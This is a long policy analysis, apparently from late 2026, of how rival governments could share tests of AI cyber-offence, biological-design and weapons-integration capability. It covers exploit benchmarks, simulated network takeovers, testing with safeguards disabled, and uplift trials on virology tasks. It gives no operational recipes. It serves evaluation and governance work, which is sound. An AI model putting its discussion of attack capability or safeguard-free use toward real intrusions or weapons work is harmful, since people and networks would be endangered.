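In July 2026, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The two institutes issued their findings on July 23, before anyone could download the model, and updated them on August 12. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

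The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines an exploit benchmark with a cyber range. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, or about five of the 16 milestones on an average flaw. GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest at the top of the scale, where Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws and the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

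On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which raised its average, since the other nine must have averaged around step 15. Four closed models had already completed the attack, and the best two did so in six and seven out of ten attempts.

The institutes call the results preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how they had to host Kimi K3. The model's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than other models' scores, which draw on more tasks and more kinds of skill. The institutes also repeat the usual caveats about the range, including its lack of active defenders.

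The testers compared Kimi K3 with US models after switching off the US models' system-level safeguards, which members of the public cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The scores therefore show a gap in underlying ability, which is probably larger than the gap in what ordinary users can get from the models. For some tasks, ordinary users may even get more from Kimi K3.

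The Decoder offers a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have included few examples of such work. This explanation fits the scores, but so do several more ordinary ones, such as Moonshot having put less effort into security tasks.

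### One model, three red lines

Suppose that two governments accept every number in the assessment and now have to decide whether Kimi K3 has crossed a red line. They might consider these three rules:

- **Average progress:** the model reaches step 24 or beyond on average, which is three-quarters of the way through "The Last Ones".
- **Any takeover:** the model completes the range at least once in ten attempts.
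- **Any full exploit:** the model achieves arbitrary code execution on at least one ExploitBench flaw.

The choice of step 24 is arbitrary, but states would have to pick some number in a real agreement too. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, is a useful comparison because its average on the range is almost the same as Kimi K3's.

| Model | Average progress | Any takeover | Any full exploit |
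|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Not crossed (step 11) | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not crossed (step 16) | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Kimi K3 | Not crossed (step 17) | **Crossed** (1 in 10) | Not crossed (0 of 41) |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | Crossed (step 28.5) | Crossed (6 and 7 in 10) | Crossed (20 of 41 on average) |

Kimi K3 passes under two of the three rules and fails under the third. Opus 4.6, which averaged one step fewer, passes under all three. The average-progress rule can also miss models clearly able to take over the network. The first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested completed the attack in three of ten runs, but it would have passed because it averaged 22 steps.

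The best rule depends on the threat model. A criminal gang attacking poorly defended companies can keep trying. UK AISI estimated that a full run on the range with GLM-5.2 costs roughly $46. If Kimi K3 costs about the same, ten attempts come to less than $500, and one takeover in ten is enough. Against an actively defended network, nine failures might get the gang caught before the tenth attempt, so reliability matters more. The full-exploit rule would suit a government concerned mainly about a rival's spies.

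The rules also affect the two countries' companies differently. Only American models cross the threshold here under the average-progress and full-exploit rules, while the Chinese model also crosses it under the any-takeover rule. Each government would have a reason to prefer the version that spares its own companies and could defend that preference on technical grounds, so they would do better to choose the rule before seeing the scores.

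Even with a rule as absolute as "any success", whether a model crosses the line can depend on how it is tested. GPT-5.5 doesn't cross the full-exploit line in Lee and Brumley's standard set-up, but it does on one of 41 flaws when they run it with OpenAI's tools. An agreement that uses such a rule would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and whether testers may pool their results across attempts.

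### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Experts who share a country and a language have also struggled to agree on a model's cyber ability. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was a leap forward at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept the model from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software.

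Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview was overhyped. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Marcus relayed the complaint that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that the role of humans in its discoveries was unclear. GPT-5.5 then appeared to match Mythos Preview, scoring 71.4% to its 68.6% on expert puzzles in UK AISI's tests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had been accused of alarmism about the model, put himself at "50/50" on that question.

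That June, the research group Epoch AI combined public results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. These results supported Anthropic's claim about exploits.

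Epoch AI found two reasons why people had thought otherwise. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good, rather than with the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Others had relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out in May, were hard enough to show the difference. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's creators verified the results and transcripts.

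The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, because no public benchmark was hard enough to measure it. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

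Epoch AI tentatively attributes the model's advantage in finding flaws mostly to fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, which seems fair. This means that Anthropic's statement combined one claim with strong support and another that nobody could properly test. A shared benchmark would have to score the two abilities separately and record exactly which model version the testers used.

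### Ranges after Mythos

Within a few months, "The Last Ones" went from unsolved to routinely solved by the best models, so UK AISI has built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no planted route to takeover. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never solved it.

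GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, a set-up error gave the model a head start, the testers had disabled its safeguards, and the simulation had no security team. The model still had to find its own way in, which removes one of the main objections to the older range. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI admitted the speed of progress had caught it off guard.

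Complete takeovers on Zero Energy went from none of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to all of GPT-6 Astra's, so a threshold based on that count would have given no warning. A yellow line would have to be based on partial progress or on an easier range, and governments would need new ranges ready before models had beaten the old ones. UK AISI has not yet reported Zero Energy results for any other company's models.

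Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular gives models objectives to achieve against current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category and had no success against fully hardened targets. These results are compatible with Astra's successes in OpenAI's own expert tests, since the targets differed and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

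Irregular also found almost no change in evasion, with an average success rate of 52% for Astra and 51% for its predecessor. If evasion lags behind other skills, ranges without defenders will overstate the danger to well-guarded networks. Adding defenders would make a range more realistic but harder to share, because two governments would have to agree on how good the defenders should be, and neither would want to reveal how it protects its own systems.

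### Can a test separate attack from defence?

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, just as attackers have to find it before they can exploit it. UK AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a real cloud computing set-up, and one found a five-step path by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. The search cost under £150. UK AISI says the work resembled what its ranges test, so a model that scored badly on a range would probably have been less useful to the defenders.

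Some tasks mainly test attack or mainly test defence. Lee and Brumley describe an earlier benchmark, BountyBench, that gives separate scores for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in web applications. Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests whether a model can turn reports about attackers into rules for spotting them. It is the only benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that focuses explicitly on defence, so existing indexes measure attack far more than defence. Governments could correct this with fairly little effort by pairing each exploit task with a repair task on the same flaw.

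Separate scores wouldn't sort the abilities into offensive and defensive ones, though, because defenders also use the skills that attackers need. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at building exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Companies also pay security firms to break into their networks with permission, which is much like the task on a cyber range. Those companies can use evasion to check whether their alarms work. A red line on any of these abilities would therefore restrict defenders as well as attackers, and a government might reasonably refuse to accept one.

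Repairing flaws can also help attackers directly. ExploitBench gives the model a patch at the start, because a patch shows where the flaw was. When a software company publishes a fix, a capable model can use it to work out an attack on everyone who hasn't installed it yet. The balance between attackers and defenders then depends on how fast people update their systems, which a test of the model cannot measure. The UK government has begun trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, partly because synthetic tests give only "a limited understanding", according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026). Such trials could measure how much faster defenders find and fix flaws with a model's help, and a government could consider that figure alongside the model's attack score when deciding who should have access.

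## How is biological design capability measured?

Evaluators test a model on parts of the work of building a biological weapon, or on harmless imitations of it, and infer how much the model could help with the whole task. They cannot test this directly by letting a model help someone build a weapon and seeing whether it works. Cyber evaluations can be more direct, because evaluators can let a model attack a simulated company on a cyber range and count the takeovers.

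General language models and biological design tools need different tests. General models, such as GPT and Claude, matter mainly because they can advise people, so evaluators want to know whether a person does better with the advice. Biological design tools are trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material, so evaluators want to know whether the designs would work. The two kinds of system increasingly overlap. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) warns that the risk changes fundamentally once somebody connects a design tool to a general model that can plan and repeat the work.

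### Questions with an answer key

The simplest way to test a language model is to ask it multiple-choice questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A high score is weak evidence of danger, because knowing facts is a small part of making a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that overlap with training data can inflate these scores too.

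ProtocolQA, part of a collection called LAB-Bench, is a little closer to laboratory work. It uses published laboratory procedures with individual steps changed or removed. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a model has to work out which step needs fixing in each of 82 multiple-choice questions. The model still picks from a list, and the original procedures are public.

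The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a harder test that measures how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. It originally had 322 questions, many with images, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

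*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, in which each question has four to ten statements and the model has to identify all the true ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and help from colleagues. They averaged about 22%.

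Models passed that mark some time ago. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025 on questions from their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives Astra a score of about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts. Astra also scored about 61% on a second version of the test that SecureBio had made more resistant to shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain the result.

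The comparison with experts is inexact. The experts answered only questions in their own fields, while the models answered all of them. Working alone for half an hour also limits an expert, since in practice virologists can ask a colleague or return to the problem the next day.

Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. SecureBio leaves out questions a model refuses to answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero on one of their tests. A model that refused half the questions and got 60% of the others right would score 60% under the first rule and 30% under the second. This is another reason to test with safeguards off, as SecureBio did with one variant of Astra.

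### What people manage with a model's help

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight benchmarks. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, typically one each, with or without AI. Participants had 13 hours for the longest tasks.

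Access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" compares odds; the success rate was about three and a half times as high with models. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. The widest gap was on a coding task from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use biological software. Novices with AI scored 78% on the task, and those without scored 17%.

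These effects are large, but they partly reflect how well the models themselves answer test questions. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%, so the novices' involvement lowered the score. AI made a clear difference on every benchmark except a long virology task for which every participant received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where a model would have helped. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, so its result is weak evidence.

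*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received goals, safety training and a well-equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

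Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had internet access but no AI. On the easiest of the three, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no benefit to more than a doubling of the success rate.

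The trial was too small to show whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, because far fewer people finished than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the trial doesn't prove that AI doesn't help.

### Why a high score may not mean high uplift

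The laboratory participants had access to o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on a written test. Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for why it didn't help more. First, experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Second, people may use the models badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching somebody do a delicate job teaches more than reading about it.

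In a later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found a less reassuring reason by going back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One of the tasks began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had tried a plan that could work, and 41% of them finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting the planning step right, of whom only 12 finished. That implied a success rate about half as high and suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle.

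Many of the others had followed bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift, though nobody has run one yet. Their report still weakens the argument that inexperience will keep novices from harming themselves or others. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

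All of this evidence concerns novices. There is much less about trained scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a simple laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. The work shows that a model can contribute useful ideas when people handle the equipment, but it doesn't compare scientists with and without a model.

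Evaluators also turn to written tests because they have little time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the model's release. A laboratory trial like the one in 2025 takes eight weeks to run, and the 2025 results appeared six months after the last session. Governments will therefore have to make most release decisions using written tests. They could still use occasional trials to learn how much real help a given score implies.

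### Rating the design tools

The most systematic attempt to rate biological design tools is the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its researchers found 1,131 tools through literature searches and expert suggestions. They narrowed these to 367 with potentially advanced capabilities, then chose 57 for full assessment to cover eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties. *BioTIER* (2026) summarises the index's criteria as capabilities, misuse potential, accessibility and technological maturity.

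RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as "Red" (high concern) and 15 as "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up). The other 29 need no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source.

The index is good for deciding which tools to examine first, but it isn't a capability test, and Zakaria recommends that evaluators now test the priority tools in greater depth. Because the score includes accessibility, two tools that can do the same thing may get different colours if one is free to download and the other isn't. Including accessibility makes sense for a government setting priorities, but not for a shared threshold. The index also needs frequent updates, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building an observatory to update the ratings continuously.

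Compute thresholds do little to narrow the search, since specialised tools such as ESM3 fall well below the general limits. Zakaria points out that many tools need only modest computing power and open biological datasets. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* considers it an open question whether risk is related to compute at all in these tools. It also notes that a fairly large number of research groups build these tools, while only a handful of companies build the leading language models. The 1,131 tools in the index come from 76 countries, so an agreement between two governments would miss many of them.

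Even a complete list of tools would soon be out of date, because language models can now build them. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test of whether an AI agent can re-create a published tool from limited information. Some developers withhold details of their tools to prevent misuse, but this protection fails if an agent can work out the missing details. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the ReproBAIT tasks, so it sometimes beat the published results. Anyone who can use a large model without its safeguards may therefore be able to build a small tool that no compute threshold would catch.

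Testing what a design tool can do is difficult. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple statistics, such as sequence length, without understanding any biology. It also describes a study in which a language model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein designs were.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It sets design problems in eight categories of biological risk and matches each to existing laboratory measurements, so graders can score the answers without making anything new. It also compares language models with and without design tools, which shows how much the tools add. Its main weakness is probably that existing measurements provide little information about designs unlike anything scientists have measured, which are the designs that worry people most.

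### Harmless stand-ins

To test new designs physically, evaluators need a harmless proxy, which is an organism, sequence or task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one but can't cause the same harm. The virus in the 2025 laboratory trial was a proxy. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tests ways of screening genetic designs, uses 100 proxies for toxins and 100 ordinary sequences for comparison, and publishes neither set. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory.

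Chinese researchers also use benign proxies. *敲响警钟* ("Sounding the Alarm") (沈, 2026) reports that a team from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University tested 11 commercial language models on a biosecurity task, then assembled four benign proxies in an ordinary laboratory to check that the computer results held up physically. Rival states would therefore only have to agree on which proxies to use, not on whether proxies are acceptable.

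A proxy can also give strong evidence of design ability. Researchers have used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, and Zakaria reports that some of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Nobody can say with confidence how well this ability carries over to viruses that infect humans. Evaluators can check a cyber range against a more realistic one, but validating the biological proxy would require the experiment it is meant to avoid.

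### Why biology is harder to share than cyber

International law is one obstacle to testing whether a model's biological designs work. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and China have both joined, bans developing and producing biological weapons. A government that made a dangerous organism to test a model's design could breach the convention. Even if its purpose were defensive, a rival might reasonably see the work as a weapons programme. Cyber evaluators don't face this problem when they let a model destroy a simulated network.

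The questions are sensitive too. A good troubleshooting test lists the places where people get stuck, and its answer key explains how to get past them. SecureBio's second pathogen test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, is even more sensitive because, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons. A government might hesitate to give such a test to an ally, let alone a rival. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because future models would train on them. Some participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public benchmarks online.

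A computer can check whether a model has captured a flag, and it can mark the VCT, but only because virologists wrote and reviewed the questions first. Open-ended plans need expert judges, and few people know enough about both the pathogen and the laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues think even experts are reaching the point where they can no longer reliably evaluate the models. If American and Chinese judges gave the same plan different marks, there might be nobody both sides trusted to settle the disagreement.

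### What a joint test could use

A joint test could start with harmless proxies that both sides' scientists agree on and questions that no model has seen. Unpublished experimental results are a useful source of such questions. Turner describes how OpenAI collected 21 of them from seven academics and asked its model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Each country could contribute unpublished results on harmless organisms. The set would have to be much larger than 21, and, as with new software flaws, each side would have to keep its contributions away from its own companies or score them separately.

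The two governments would also need to fix a human baseline by agreeing on who the novices are, how long they have, and what they can use. The 2025 trial's limit of two weeks' laboratory experience is a reasonable place to start, because it is easier to check than "basic technical background". Keeping the comparison group away from AI is becoming harder, since search engines now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues blocked these tools, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. The governments could save money by running one careful comparison group and reusing its results for later models, but later participants might differ from the earlier ones in ways unrelated to AI. Each country should probably run the comparison group at least once, to find out whether their novices perform equally well without AI.

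The hardest thing to agree on is what to do when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be. Companies have tended to take precautions when in doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI later used the same words about Astra's cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule out" works well enough as a rule for one cautious company, but it is far too loose for rivals, because it lets an optimist rule out a danger after a quick look and a determined sceptic refuse to rule out anything.

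Experts at the same institution can read the evidence very differently. A 2024 RAND study found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also from RAND, argued that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Models had improved between the two papers, but both conclusions are easy to defend as long as nobody specifies how much uplift matters.

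A common rule would have to specify how much uplift a test must exclude, and with what confidence. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, the pooled estimate ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times the normal success rate. The mid-2025 models would have counted as dangerous under a rule that required a trial to exclude a doubling of novices' success. They would have passed if the rule referred to a tripling instead, or if it treated a model as dangerous only when a trial proved that it helped at all.

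Rival states should prefer a rule that keeps a model restricted until trials rule out uplift. If they needed proof of uplift before restricting a model, a government that wanted to protect its own companies could run a small, careless trial and find nothing. Under the preferred rule, a careless trial would leave the model restricted, so the government would have a reason to run a good one.

This rule would require large trials. If 6.6% of the comparison group succeeded, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate, even if the model gave no help. With easier proxy tasks that 20% of unaided novices could complete, about 130 people in each group would be enough. Two governments that used the same tasks could also each recruit half the participants and pool the results.

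The two governments wouldn't need to run a trial for every model. If a model does worse on a good troubleshooting test than novices with an internet connection, novices are unlikely to learn much from it. Both governments could agree to clear it on that evidence, provided they had tried hard to bring out its abilities. The leading models score far above those novices, so a written test can no longer rule out dangerous uplift from them, and a higher score adds little to what governments already know.

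## What would count as a dangerous weapons-integration capability?

Weapons integration means connecting an AI model to weapons, targeting or military command, so that its output affects the use of force. It is the least developed of the three areas because testing the model alone reveals little about the danger. Most of the danger comes from the sensors that feed the model, the weapon or officer that acts on its output, and the orders under which a military uses the system.

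Suppose a model recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for tanks. On a test range with equal numbers of each, about 1% of the vehicles it identifies as tanks are actually lorries. On a road with a hundred lorries for every tank, that share rises to about half, even though the model's error rate is the same. These mistakes waste time if the model only flags vehicles for an analyst to check, but they can kill people if it guides a missile.

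A rival would also have trouble finding the systems to test. It is extremely hard to tell from outside whether a drone or satellite runs AI software at all, as the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl points out in a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which came out of an unofficial US–China dialogue. An inspector who got close enough to find out might also learn other secrets.

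### Weapons that select and engage targets

Some properties of an autonomous weapon are fairly easy to measure. Testers can record how often it picks the wrong target in good conditions, then repeat the test with fog, decoys, damaged vehicles and jammed signals. They can order it to stop and time how long it takes to stand down, including when the radio link is poor. They can also check whether it stays inside the area and time limits its operator set.

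Diplomats have already listed many of these properties in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Under the draft, states should make sure that people can deactivate such a weapon "in a timely manner" or that it can disable itself. They should limit its types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the number of attacks it can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, and states should test it in realistic simulations. The draft gives no figures. "Timely" could mean two seconds or ten minutes, so a shared benchmark would have to specify the time allowed.

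A shared benchmark would also need common test conditions. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) is a possible starting point. Published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, it describes realistic situations in which a military might use these weapons and includes legal questions for discussion. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops in which delegates could work through the scenarios. Governments would have to add a scoring rule before the scenarios could serve as a benchmark.

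Other properties are hard to score. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the advantage of destroying a particular bridge can change within a day. An enemy will also invent decoys that no tester has thought of. A government would be reluctant to share its detailed results, because a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails would show an enemy how to defeat it.

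### The American and Chinese definitions

Governments have to agree on which weapons need a test before they can agree on the test itself. The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A weapon is semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it is meant to attack individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

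China's definition is much narrower. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal;
- it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

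In a 2022 paper, China used similar characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called others "acceptable" if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

A hypothetical drone is designed to attack air-defence radars. Its operator marks out an area and launches it. The drone searches the area for an hour, selects any enemy radar it finds and attacks it without human approval. Under the American directive, this is clearly an autonomous weapon. It falls outside the Chinese definition because the operator can call it back by radio, it attacks only radars, and its software doesn't learn during the flight.

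The table adds two variants of the drone and compares the national definitions with the wording that the UN experts adopted in September 2026.

| System | US directive | China's papers | UN experts' wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses any radar in an area; operator can recall it | Autonomous | Outside the definition | Inside |
| Can attack only the particular radar unit its operator selected | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Probably outside |
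| Attacks whatever it finds, cannot be recalled, and learns new behaviour in flight | Autonomous | Inside | Inside |

The two national definitions also serve different purposes. The American one mostly determines which weapons senior officials must specially review before development and again before use, which makes it more like a yellow line in the terms used for AI models. The directive also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no maximum error rate. China's definition describes what China considers unacceptable, which is closer to a red line.

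China could therefore support a ban on "autonomous weapons" while building the radar-hunting drone. It would give up little, since few commanders want a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and that they cannot stop. Still, two of the Chinese characteristics would make good test items. A tester can send a stop command, and can compare a weapon's behaviour before and after a mission to see whether it has learned anything.

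The American definition isn't settled either. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The United States, China and Russia all belong to it, and it works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In October 2025, Liu wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the experts might well fail to agree, and that the definition and human control were among the main obstacles.

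They agreed on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 of their report describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

Shortly before the group adopted the report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how to read this description, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. He said the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon still fits the description if it is given a category of targets to choose from. He distinguished such a category from a specific group of targets that the attack's planners have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. So the first drone in the table fits the description, and the second probably doesn't.

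Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The final text refers to components "operating together". EJIL: Talk! argues that this could cover much looser networks, in which one sensor finds a target, a second system confirms it and a third attacks it, with the roles changing from hour to hour. The chair said the new wording meant essentially the same as the old. If the looser reading is right, nobody can say in advance exactly which equipment makes up the weapon, so a tester wouldn't know what to test.

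The agreement also hid large differences between states, which emerged when they discussed the report a week later. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for treaty negotiations. China asked for a next step that everybody could accept. Türkiye had already stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control.

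Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that in October the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. That month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to the same article.

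At the CCW's review conference in November, states agreed to more talks that aim to produce rules by 2028. This fell short of the Peruvian proposal. According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, so the 128 countries have no mandate to write a treaty.

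By the end of 2026, the talks had therefore produced a shared description of the weapons but no limit that a tester could apply. A limit based on results might be easier to accept than one based on methods. For example, governments could require a weapon to stand down within a fixed number of seconds of an order and let each state decide how to achieve this. Russia would keep the choice of methods it wants, and everyone would have something to measure.

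### AI that advises commanders

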